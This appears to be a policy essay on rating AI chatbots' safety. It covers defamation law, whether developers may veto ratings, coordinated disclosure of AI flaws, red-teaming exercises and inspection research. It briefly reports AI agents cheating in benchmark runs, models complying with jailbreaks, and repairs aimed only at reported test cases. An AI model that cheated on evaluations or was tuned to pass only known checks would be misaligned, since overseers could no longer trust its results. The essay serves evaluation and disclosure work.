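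The Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). Bose had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court held that appeal judges must examine the evidence of malice for themselves, and it found that Consumers Union had only described something hard to describe imprecisely. Neither side had disputed that the actual malice standard applied, so the court did not decide whether it governs every disparagement suit. A company that sues for disparagement normally also has to show that the false statement cost it money.

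A later case shows how a rater can lose that protection. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it tipped up in a test of sudden steering. Suzuki sued in 1996, arguing that the testers had set out to make the Samurai fail. It had evidence that they changed the course after the Samurai completed the usual one without tipping. A federal appeals court decided that a jury should hear the case. They settled in 2004 without any payment, and Consumers Union, the magazine's publisher, stood by its test.

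An overall grade is harder to challenge in court than an individual factual claim. In *Aviation Charter v. Aviation Research Group* (2005), a charter airline sued a firm that had given it a poor safety rating. The federal appeals court found that the rating reflected the firm's own weighing of many pieces of data, so nobody could prove it false. Honest raters also judge the same AI companies differently. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, scored the written safety policies of twelve developers and put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21 per cent against 20. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, considers much more than written policies and puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

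Plumbline's safest statement is its most precise one, which gives the test dates and settings and reports that pharmacists marked 360 of Tilly's 4,000 replies unsafe. Plumbline should keep the transcripts as proof. If the pharmacists change their definition of "unsafe" after seeing Tilly do well, they need to record the reason and regrade the other chatbots too. Plumbline can call Tilly a poor choice for families, since that is a judgment based on facts it has disclosed, but it would need separate evidence to claim that Orrin knew about the fatal phrasing and ignored it.

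A rater also has to avoid claiming more precision than its results support. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan found Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. A rater would be wrong to call that model safer than one scoring 5 per cent. A court might well excuse this as an honest mistake, but it would still mislead customers.

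All this is American law. In England the publisher of a defamatory statement has to prove that it was true, although a company that sues must first show serious financial loss.

### What raters actually do

None of the well-known raters appears to require a company's consent to publish. The raters differ more in how they let companies take part.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers, from system documentation to news reports. On 20 April it invited all nine to add information by e-mailing them a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A panel of seven outside experts graded all nine, including those that had not answered. The methodology does not mention showing companies their grades before publication.

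The four companies that did not answer the survey received the four lowest scores. This may be partly because they do less about safety, as the reviewers' criticisms suggest, but not answering can itself lower a score. Answering is one of the index's 37 indicators, and a company that does not answer loses the chance to describe practices it has never made public. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. This could change a ranking when scores are close. Z.ai, which answered, finished 0.01 points above Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

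SaferAI doesn't need developers' cooperation, because it scores only what companies publish. It applies 65 criteria to each safety policy and prints the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can point to the judgment it disputes. However, Stelling and colleagues' ranking omits six companies that promised such a policy at a 2024 summit in Seoul but published none. One of them, Mistral, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index. The twelve rated companies had a median score of 18 per cent. Counting the six missing policies as zero would lower it to 13.5 per cent, which seems a fairer description of how well the companies that made the promise have kept it.

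Gray Swan says its researchers test each new release and "publish every result" in its tracker. Gray Swan does not say on the tracker's main page whether it asks developers for permission or warns them, but the page offers a way to report errors and a public log of changes. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control. TechCrunch asked several of the developers for comment on the results. Faisal adds that Gray Swan has a written policy on conflicts of interest but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. This gives it a commercial reason to keep developers happy, even if none of them has a veto. Its promise to publish every result is a useful safeguard because outsiders can notice when a major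 release is missing.

The US government did not need DeepSeek's permission to evaluate its models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing institute, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models alongside American ones. DeepSeek had released the models for anyone to download, so the institute ran them on its own servers. Under a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. The announcement included no reply from DeepSeek and quoted the commerce secretary warning against relying on foreign AI, so readers had reason to check the method with particular care.

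Consumer Reports does not have to ask manufacturers for consent because it buys the products it rates. It buys them anonymously, at retail prices, and accepts no free samples. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, buys most of the cars it crash-tests from dealers. A carmaker can ask the institute to test a model early and pay for the vehicle, but cannot stop it from testing a car already on sale.

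| Rater | Asked permission | Told the company beforehand | Company's chance to comment | If the company refuses or stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes, through a survey | Survey answers | Graded anyway |
| SaferAI | No | Not stated | Not stated | Rated if it has published a policy |
| Gray Swan | Not stated | Not stated | Error reports after publication | Every result published |
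| US government, on DeepSeek | No | Not stated | No reply printed | Model free to download |
| US Government Accountability Office | No | No | Replies printed in the report | Published anyway |
| Common Sense Media | No | Yes, through a request for information | Factual corrections | Tested anyway |
| Consumer Reports | No | Usually not | Varies | Product bought in a shop |

### Reasons to ask for consent

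The most practical argument for consent is that outsiders can set up a product incorrectly. Database vendors have long, and reasonably, said this about benchmarks. Dicken, who favours open benchmarking, lists configuration, storage, data size and server location among the factors that affect results. AI systems are at least as sensitive to setup. For example, the institute's DeepSeek figures are for the downloaded models, and someone using DeepSeek's own app might have encountered extra filters.

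Apple's dispute with Consumer Reports shows how a rater can deal with a configuration problem without giving the company a veto. In December 2016 Consumer Reports declined to recommend new MacBook Pro laptops because their battery life varied widely between trials. Apple investigated and found that the testers had used a developer setting to turn off the browser's cache, which triggered a bug. Apple fixed the bug, Consumer Reports tested again, and in January it recommended the laptops. Both sides had been partly right, since the setting was unusual but the bug was real. If the first result had needed Apple's approval, Apple could have fixed the bug without customers hearing about it. But the first rating might have been more accurate if Apple had seen the figures before publication.

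Confidentiality is a good reason to require the developer's consent when the developer has shared secrets with the tester, but a tester who uses only a customer account hasn't received any. Some of the tester's transcripts may still be dangerous to publish, such as one containing a working jailbreak for weapons advice, but the tester can leave those out and still publish the failure rate.

The third argument concerns the harm a wrong rating can do. A school district might drop Tilly within a week of Plumbline's report, and a small company might not survive long enough to prove the report wrong. Legal remedies are slow (sixteen years passed between the Samurai's rating and the settlement), and under the actual malice standard a company can lose even when the rating was mistaken. So the developer has a strong claim to see the evidence and correct errors before publication. A right to refuse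 goes much further, because it would let the company suppress accurate ratings as well as mistaken ones.

### What a veto does to the average

Suppose Plumbline expands its medicines test to ten chatbots and knows the true failure rate of each. From best to worst, the rates are 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14, 20 and 30 per cent. Tilly's rate is 9 per cent, and the average is 10 per cent.

If each company may refuse publication and the worst three do, the seven remaining rates add up to 36 and average about 5.1 per cent. The published average has almost halved, although every chatbot gives the same advice as before. If three companies had dropped out at random, the average might have risen or fallen in any one rating, but over many ratings it would stay at about 10 per cent.

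Orrin would have a fair complaint too. Tilly came seventh of ten in the full table and was slightly safer than average, but in the shortened table it is last, with a failure rate well above the published average. If Orrin therefore refuses next year, the average will fall again, to 4.5 per cent, and the chatbot with 7 per cent will be last, which gives its developer a reason to refuse as well.

It also matters when a rater asks for consent. A company asked after the test can see its score before deciding, while one asked beforehand has to guess how it will do, though its own safety team can probably guess quite well. A right to refuse publication therefore selects for good results more accurately than a right to refuse testing.

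Plumbline could reduce the damage by printing "refused" beside the three missing names. Readers would then know that the average covers seven of the ten chatbots, but they would still know little about the other three. If the three failure rates could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the average for all ten could be anywhere between 3.6 and 33.6 per cent.

In theory, readers should assume the worst about a company that refuses a public rating, since a company with a good score would want it known. That assumption would push all but the worst companies to agree. But people don't seem suspicious enough for this to work fully. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess what was withheld. Players tended to withhold low numbers, and the guesses were too high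 on average. Parents choosing a chatbot have less time than the players to think about what a missing rating means, and many will see only the headline.

The real index shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July ranking averaged 1.27 points out of a possible 4.3, about a D+. If the institute had graded only the five that answered its survey, the average would have been 1.83, between a C- and a C. The comparison is imperfect because not answering may have lowered some of the other four companies' scores. Even so, the shorter table would have left out all three companies that failed.

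### The public's claim, and its limits

A veto would also change how raters behave before any company used it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the hope of being invited back can shape what evaluators conclude, and that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independence cannot prevent this. He gives a comic example of an evaluator who worries that he will lose a job offer and his next assignment if his report is less than glowing. He is writing about evaluators who depend on a developer for access. A consumer group that buys its own subscriptions is largely free of that pressure today, but if it needed permission to publish, it would have to consider how each rating might affect its chances of getting permission again.

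The public has its own claim to information about how a product on sale behaves, because the public gets hurt when the product fails. A consent rule would have let any of the four companies in the Government Accountability Office's terrorism test keep its result from Congress. Instead, Anthropic and Google replied in the same report, where readers could compare their replies with the results.

The public has a weaker claim to ratings of a version that is not yet on sale, and Orrin might stop showing early versions of Tilly to anyone if it could not control the release of the figures. Requiring consent for such versions is reasonable, provided the requirement ends when the version goes on sale. It is harder to defend for a model that a company relies on internally, because outsiders may bear some of the risk without ever being able to open an account.

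## Telling the developer about a finding before publishing it

Even a developer that cannot veto a rating has good reason to want to see the findings before the public does. Security researchers have shown software companies their findings before publication for decades, and most proposals for AI borrow from this practice. It is meant to get security holes repaired before criminals can use them, but a chatbot's bad answers only sometimes pose that risk.

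### From private report to publication

Someone who finds a security flaw first reports it privately to the company responsible for the software and explains how to reproduce the flaw. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency wrote with the National Security Agency and partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, describes what the company should do next. The company should acknowledge the report, ideally within two or three business days. Its staff should check that the flaw is real, judge how dangerous it is, write a fix and let the finder test it. They should also look for similar flaws. The company should then release the fix and publish an advisory.

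If the company does not answer, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that contacts the companies involved and manages the timetable. CISA also coordinates cases. Poireault (2026) reported its move in September from CERT/CC's platform to its own in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers the start and end of this process, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the repair work in between. ISO (2018) describes ISO/IEC 29147 as giving vendors requirements and recommendations on disclosing vulnerabilities. ISS's *ISO/IEC 29147:2018* (2018), the entry in Serbia's standards catalogue, makes clear that companies follow the standard by choice. The standard does not set a single deadline for everyone.

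In practice, finders and coordinators set the deadlines. The best known is that of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) announced the team's current rule on 13 November. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives companies half as long as Project Zero does. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the time the company allows for flaws that its models find in other people's software.

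| | Time from report to publication | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Decided case by case |
| Anthropic, for flaws in others' software | 90 days; from 1 January 2027, 30 for the most serious flaws and 45 for the rest | 7 days |

Project Zero and CERT/CC publish on the due date whether or not a fix exists, though both make exceptions.

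### Why fixed deadlines replaced open-ended waiting

Under the older custom, the finder kept a flaw secret until the company had a fix. Project Zero's researchers had worked that way for more than a decade, and Project Zero (2019) says the results were not "particularly compelling". Many fixes took over six months, some never came, and attackers were meanwhile finding many of the same flaws themselves. CERT/CC, which announced its 45-day deadline in October 2000, also supports having a deadline because frustrated finders with no responsible way to publish will release everything at once to force the company to act.

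By July 2025, Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws, counting those fixed or still open, and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. Over seven years, one company became 40 per cent faster at responding to reports about the same product. Software companies had other reasons to improve in those years, so deadlines cannot explain all of the improvement. But the figures suggest that companies can usually meet a deadline.

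AI is now the main reason for shortening the deadlines. According to Silvanovich, language models help attackers find flaws faster and work out almost immediately what a patch repairs. Project Zero has therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a fix. Software companies told the team that a sudden change could expose users while the companies were still speeding up their repairs. They also worried that flaws with a deadline would be fixed before more serious ones without one, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change.

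The companies have a point about capacity. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Some of the reports may have been too recent for a patch, but finding flaws has clearly become easier than fixing them.

### Which parts of the routine suit AI

Anyone who follows the steps can usually reproduce an ordinary security flaw, but many AI flaws appear in only some replies. A repair may lower the failure rate without bringing it to zero. Suppose a certain phrasing makes Orrin's chatbot Tilly recommend a fatal dose, and Orrin repairs the flaw, then tries the phrasing 30 times without a failure. Orrin can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. It would need about 300 tries without a failure to lower that limit to 1 per cent. A deadline that depended on whether the flaw was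 "fixed" would therefore lead to long arguments. Project Zero had similar arguments over online services, whose code outsiders cannot inspect, and no longer lets the question of whether a flaw is fixed affect the publication date. A flaw that appears only some of the time justifies a few extra days at the start, so the developer can rerun the test, but not a longer wait for a perfect repair.

Some AI flaws can't be fixed quickly or without side effects. Orrin could block one phrasing in an afternoon, but changing the way Tilly reasons about medicines might take months of retraining and make other answers worse. If publication would help someone build a weapon, slow repair is a reason to delay longer. Software policies make similar allowances. CERT/CC extends its deadline when a repair means changing a technical standard, and Anthropic negotiates when critical infrastructure is affected. If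 the flaw is bad advice about painkillers, slow repair is a reason to publish sooner, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw.

Developers need less time before publication to fix a flaw in a hosted chatbot than in software that customers install, because they can update the chatbot for everyone at once. With models that people download, a long delay does little to stop an attacker who has kept an old copy, since nobody can recall those copies.

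Flaws can also come back. If Orrin updates Tilly in August and the fatal phrasing works again, allowing a fresh 90 days for each recurrence could keep the public uninformed indefinitely. When a fix proved incomplete, Project Zero's 2020 policy, described by Security Magazine, was to add the new details to the existing report, which might already be public, and set no new deadline. The same rule would suit AI. If a published flaw recurs, there should be no further delay, though a quite different phrasing with the same effect should count as a new flaw.

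The best argument for a longer delay is that a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the slowest company needs time to respond too. The delay still needs a limit. CISA warns that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak, and that attackers may find the flaw independently during a long embargo. A single publication date for all the companies, a little later than usual, seems a reasonable compromise.

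A finding of bias needs no security delay. Criminals can't exploit the knowledge that a hiring system marks women down, but applicants may miss out on jobs every week the finding is withheld. The developer needs only enough time to check it. The same applies to most failure rates, including Tilly's 9 per cent.

### AI flaw reports and a centre to pass them on

In 2025, 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security proposed a version of the routine for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise it. A tester would fill in a standard report covering

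- the system and the time of the test;
- what went wrong and how to reproduce it;
- which of the developer's policies the behaviour violates;
- tags that help the developer decide what to repair first;
- for bad replies, how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.

In its report on the fatal phrasing, Plumbline might include the version of Tilly's app, the date, and the fact that the phrasing produced a fatal dose in 47 of 50 tries. Orrin can see from that rate that the result was no fluke, and can compare the rate with its own results after a repair.

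Developers would publish rules of engagement that set the conditions for acceptable testing, and promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a tester had broken them. The company would then bear the burden of proof, which is easier on small testers than having to prove their good faith. Developers would also accept anonymous reports and let testers track the repair. Many companies offer only an email address, which works poorly for both anonymous reporting and tracking repairs.

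The most ambitious part of the plan is a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* had called for developers to tell each other about significant risks directly. The Center would not depend on one company's willingness to help its rivals, but its central store of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves.

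*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting form that avoids much of this danger because by default it keeps no copy of the reports. The form has only six required fields, and the tester chooses which developers, coordinators and databases receive the result. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the tester to the appropriate authorities instead, because even sending the evidence may be illegal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. The paper leaves it to future work to measure whether the form leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

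### What happened when 495 hackers reported AI flaws

In August 2024, organisers at the DEF CON hacking conference tried flaw reporting on a large scale. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a reward, a participant had to show that the model fell short of its published documentation, in which the organisers had deliberately claimed too much. Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

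Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common problem was that a hacker had presented a single bad reply, of a kind already known, as a flaw. Such a reply might indicate a systematic weakness, or it might just be an occasional error to be expected from the system. The reviewers began paying $50 for an interesting single case and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. They then received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that by the end of the first day they had stopped paying the $50 for them. One security engineer, frustrated by both decisions, learned to build systematic evidence and earned $2,350.

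While processing reports from the exercise, the reviewers discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo's safety filter in an unusually permissive way. The filter prompted the model to try again and refuse, rather than inserting a refusal itself, and this made jailbreaks easier. Anyone who had published a failure rate without consulting the developer might have blamed the model for a fault in the setup.

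Another participant found that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. In response, the reviewers changed the documentation to rule out legal advice. That is a legitimate answer to a complaint about misleading claims, but it did not change what the model told people. If Orrin responded to Plumbline's findings by adding "not for medical use" to Tilly's small print, Plumbline should mention the warning but not change the score.

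The reviewers could talk to participants in person, and the system recorded every prompt, so nobody could report only the failures. Few companies that take reports through an inbox have either advantage. McGregor and colleagues left open what to disclose about AI flaws and when.

### Reporting channels in 2026

The large developers all accept reports, but they divide them up in ways that outsiders find hard to follow. In the FLARE-AI survey of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that three allowed anonymous reports and nine allowed public disclosure. Only two included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed.

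OpenAI has separate forms for harmful content and security flaws, and the survey found no route to public disclosure through the content form. Anyone reporting a security incident directly to OpenAI must share the information "unconditionally", so it is unclear whether they may set a publication date. Google's reward programme for AI flaws covers three of Google's four categories of prompt attack and sends complaints about content elsewhere. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from its bounty. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

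Anthropic also gives itself more freedom to publish than it gives outsiders. From January it will publish serious flaws in other people's software after 30 days. In its bounty terms of May 2026, it asks outsiders to wait for its written confirmation, however long that takes. Anthropic justifies the 30-day period by arguing that somebody else will probably find the same flaw soon, but that argument applies just as well to flaws in its own systems. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, want a "default to disclosure" for AI flaws, as in software security, but Anthropic's current terms are closer to a default of asking permission.

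### A bias audit that told companies first

*Gender Shades* is the best-known attempt to use this routine for something like a public rating. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested how accurately face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii labelled photographs of members of parliament as male or female. All three programs were least accurate for darker-skinned women. The companies received their results in December, and the study came out in February 2018.

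In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini described the private notice as software vulnerability disclosure adapted to bias. They repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a smaller face recognition company, neither of which *Gender Shades* had tested or named.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
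| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, had all released new versions and improved greatly. Amazon and Kairos were about where the others had started, which suggests that being named made a difference. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. The named companies received private notice within weeks of the bad publicity, so the effects of the two can't be separated. They may also have been working on the problem already.

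Amazon objected that the second test had not used the latest version of its software, and that it measured a different function from the face matching that police use. Checking the version before publication takes little effort and would have removed the first objection. The other is a dispute about what the result means, and readers can judge it if the company's reply appears beside the score.

### Repairs that stop at the reported examples

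A company that learns which cases its system failed can fix those without improving the system on others. Raji and Buolamwini reused the same set of photographs, so their results cannot show how far the improvement extended to other faces.

Security researcher Maddie Stone of Project Zero counted 18 previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught using in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that companies had already patched. CISA therefore tells companies to look for the whole class of flaw, not only the one reported.

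In 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and blocked the label. More than two years later, *Wired* tested the app on thousands of animal pictures and found that it still would not identify gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Blocking the label stopped the insult, but it gives little evidence of whether the software had become better at recognising Black people. Few clear cases like this are public, partly because few testers go back with new examples, so it is hard to know how often developers make this kind of repair.

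A rater can check whether a developer has repaired only the failures it was told about by sending it a random sample of them. Suppose 360 of Tilly's 4,000 replies were unsafe, and all 360 came from 60 questions that Tilly failed six times out of ten. Plumbline picks ten of the 60 at random and sends Orrin the transcripts. If Orrin repairs only those ten, a second test will show 300 unsafe replies, and the rate will fall from 9 to 7.5 per cent, but Tilly will fail the other 50 questions as often as before. If Orrin has made Tilly safer in general, Tilly will also do better on those 50. The choice has to be random because the ten most alarming failures, for example, might be easier or harder to repair than the others.

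### Correction, reply and time to repair

People who say a company deserves notice before a rating is published may want it to have a chance to correct facts, a right of reply, or time to make repairs. These require different information and different amounts of time, and a rater can grant one without the others.

Correcting factual errors helps readers as much as it helps the company. Orrin might notice that Plumbline tested last year's version, left an experimental setting on or misgraded a reply. To spot such errors, Orrin needs the test dates, the settings, the grading rules and a sample of the failures. A score alone is not enough, as the Government Accountability Office's terrorism test showed when Anthropic replied that it could not verify the finding. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes a good model, in which the centre typically sends its draft to the company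 and the finder one to two weeks before publication and keeps the final decision. Two weeks should be enough for most ratings too. If Orrin proves an error, Plumbline corrects Orrin's score and those of any other chatbots affected by the same error.

A right of reply is for disagreements that evidence may not settle. Orrin might think the pharmacists were too strict, or say that Tilly was never meant for medical questions. Plumbline should print the reply, up to a stated length, without changing the score. CERT/CC publishes companies' statements even when they contradict its own assessment. The reply can have the same two-week deadline as the corrections, and a company should not be able to delay publication by not answering.

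Notice that gives the developer time to repair a fault protects users, and it is the only kind that can justify a long delay. It is much better suited to the fatal phrasing than to the overall score. If people ask Tilly 50,000 questions like Plumbline's each week and the 9 per cent failure rate holds, a four-week delay would mean about 18,000 more unsafe answers to people who had received no warning. Orrin might reduce that number by working quickly, but it could work just as quickly after publication, and probably under more pressure.

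Plumbline can therefore publish the score on time and hold back the phrasing. Project Zero did something similar in a trial that Willis (2025) announced. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team would name the company, the product and the deadline, but give no technical details. Plumbline could say in its June table that it had reported an urgent flaw in Tilly and give the date it would publish the details. A fixed date matters for the same reason it does in software, both here and for the repair period that OpenAI wants from its contracted assessors. The European code's usual limit of 30 business days is a sensible maximum delay for publishing details that could help someone cause harm.

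Even a short notice period gives a company time to publish its own flattering account first, or to have its lawyers write to the rater, which may be a small charity. The rater can reduce both risks by announcing its timetable in advance and giving every company the same number of days.

### Whether to score the system before or after repair

Developers can fairly say that a score for a version nobody uses any more doesn't help a buyer much. If Orrin repairs the chatbot Tilly during the two-week correction period, a parent who reads the table in June will be choosing the repaired version.

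Even so, the main score should describe the product as Plumbline found it. Orrin chose to sell that version, and Plumbline tested the other five chatbots under the same conditions. If the ranking used scores from after the repair, each company would in effect be retested after seeing some of its mistakes. The table would then partly measure how fast companies respond to Plumbline, and would be a less useful guide to the many dangers Plumbline did not test.

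Plumbline should report the repaired version in a separate column, with its own date and the results of a second test on questions Orrin has not seen. Of Tilly's 360 original unsafe replies, 60 came from the ten questions Plumbline sent to Orrin. On the other 390 questions, Tilly gave 300 unsafe replies out of 3,900, or 7.7 per cent. If the repaired version gives 117 unsafe replies on those 390 questions, the rate has fallen from 7.7 to 3 per cent. Comparing the new rate with the original 9 per cent, which includes the ten questions sent to Orrin, would overstate the improvement. Plumbline should offer the second test to all six companies. If it can retest only one or two, it should leave the ranking unchanged and report the repairs in a note.

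## Announced and unannounced inspections in other industries

Inspectors visit hospitals, kitchens and factories both with and without warning, and researchers have measured the difference. A warning may bring lasting improvement, as when a restaurant buys a better refrigerator and keeps using it. It may bring only temporary improvement, as when cooks check temperatures carefully that week and then stop. It may also lead to concealment, as when a manager forges missing temperature records the night before. An inspector might give all three kitchens the same mark, though diners gain a lot from the refrigerator, a little from the careful week and nothing from the forged records.

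### Hospitals

In the best experiment, *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 Danish public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones. They gave every hospital a date for a meeting with the inspectors and let it assume that the inspection would take place in the two days before. The inspectors kept to that schedule at the 11 hospitals with announced inspections but arrived about three months early at the other 12. Each team of one doctor and one nurse rated departments on up to 113 indicators of good practice.

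The inspectors made 16,202 usable ratings. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of ratings at surprise visits and 96.5 per cent at announced ones. After adjustment for differences between indicators, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The difference on the most critical patient safety standards was not significant either.

The trial is good evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a moderate one. Ehlers and colleagues had expected surprise to double the failure rate, from 5 to 10 per cent. The confidence interval runs from a failure rate 2.5 percentage points higher under surprise to one 1.3 points lower. Because announced visits found failures in only 3.5 per cent of ratings, surprise visits could still uncover about 70 per cent more failures without contradicting the trial. Ratings from the same hospital were also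 far more alike than the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial, so the 16,202 ratings contained less information than the same number of independent ratings would have.

The hospitals also had little to lose, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or use them for accreditation. A company facing a public rating has much more reason to prepare. Ehlers and colleagues mention that managers expecting a visit may have done nothing in response, though they could not confirm this. Hospitals in the surprise group also knew that inspectors were coming and were wrong only about the date.

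Some health systems have dropped long notice. The main American accreditation body switched to unannounced visits in 2006, partly because it thought this was the "right thing to do", according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. Australia made short notice compulsory for all its hospitals after a trial in 2017. Short notice can mean 48 hours, whereas Danish hospitals normally got months.

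Because the American visits are unannounced, they show what happens when hospital staff know they are being watched. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare 244,787 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days of admission, 7.03 per cent of the inspection-week patients had died, against 7.21 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), and at major teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

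If the inspections caused the whole gap, about 290 fewer patients died in those weeks, though the interval runs from about 25 to 540. When Barnett and colleagues shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear what the staff did differently. Infection rates and the other safety measures did not change significantly, and Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, reports the researchers' suggestion that staff were more vigilant in general. The gain disappeared when the inspectors left. Patients benefited during the inspection week, but anyone who judged the hospitals by that week would have thought them slightly safer than they usually were.

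### Air monitors

American counties must keep fine particles in the air below a federal limit, and many monitors measure them only every sixth day, on dates the government publishes a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored days with the other five. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, about the same as the difference between weekends and weekdays.

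Few things besides the monitoring schedule follow a six-day cycle, which makes it a convincing explanation for the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where a six-day monitor closed. It grew to more than 7 per cent after a month when pollution exceeded the annual limit, while counties with clean air had almost no gap. Cities were also about 10 per cent more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. The satellite passes only once a day, in mid-morning, and its data cannot identify who cut pollution, but the warnings suggest that local governments helped coordinate the cuts.

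The residents did breathe cleaner air on monitored days, so this was mostly a temporary improvement. Concealment also happens. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors for suspicious gaps in their records and found 14 metropolitan areas where clusters of monitors seemed to have been shut down strategically.

### Restaurants and fish markets

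The pandemic produced an unusually clear test of advance notice in Maricopa County, Arizona. From May 2020, health inspectors checked kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at prearranged times. They kept visiting most other kitchens unannounced. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

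Inspectors can miss things on video, so a fall in recorded violations might only mean that they saw less. Makofske therefore looked separately at five violations that staff had to rule out by doing a test on camera, such as putting a thermometer in the food. Inspectors found 53 per cent fewer of these by video, and the decrease disappeared entirely when unannounced visits resumed. Across all violations, they found 39 per cent fewer by video, but at the first unannounced visit afterwards they found 25 per cent more than before the pandemic. Kitchen staff seem to have become less careful once they knew they would be warned of inspections. Regular advance notice can therefore worsen everyday conditions as well as make inspections less accurate.

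Much shorter warnings also affect inspection results. In Las Vegas, inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino or shopping centre one after another, so staff at the later ones may hear that an inspector is in the building. Makofske (2020), in *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises*, studied 8,375 inspections of 1,312 restaurants. The same restaurant received 21 per cent more penalty points, and 31 per cent more of the violations most likely to make someone ill, when it was inspected first than when it was inspected later. The difference was concentrated in problems that staff could fix quickly. Inspectors chose the order themselves, which is a weakness of the study, but the result held up when Makofske tested whether that choice or inspector fatigue could explain it.

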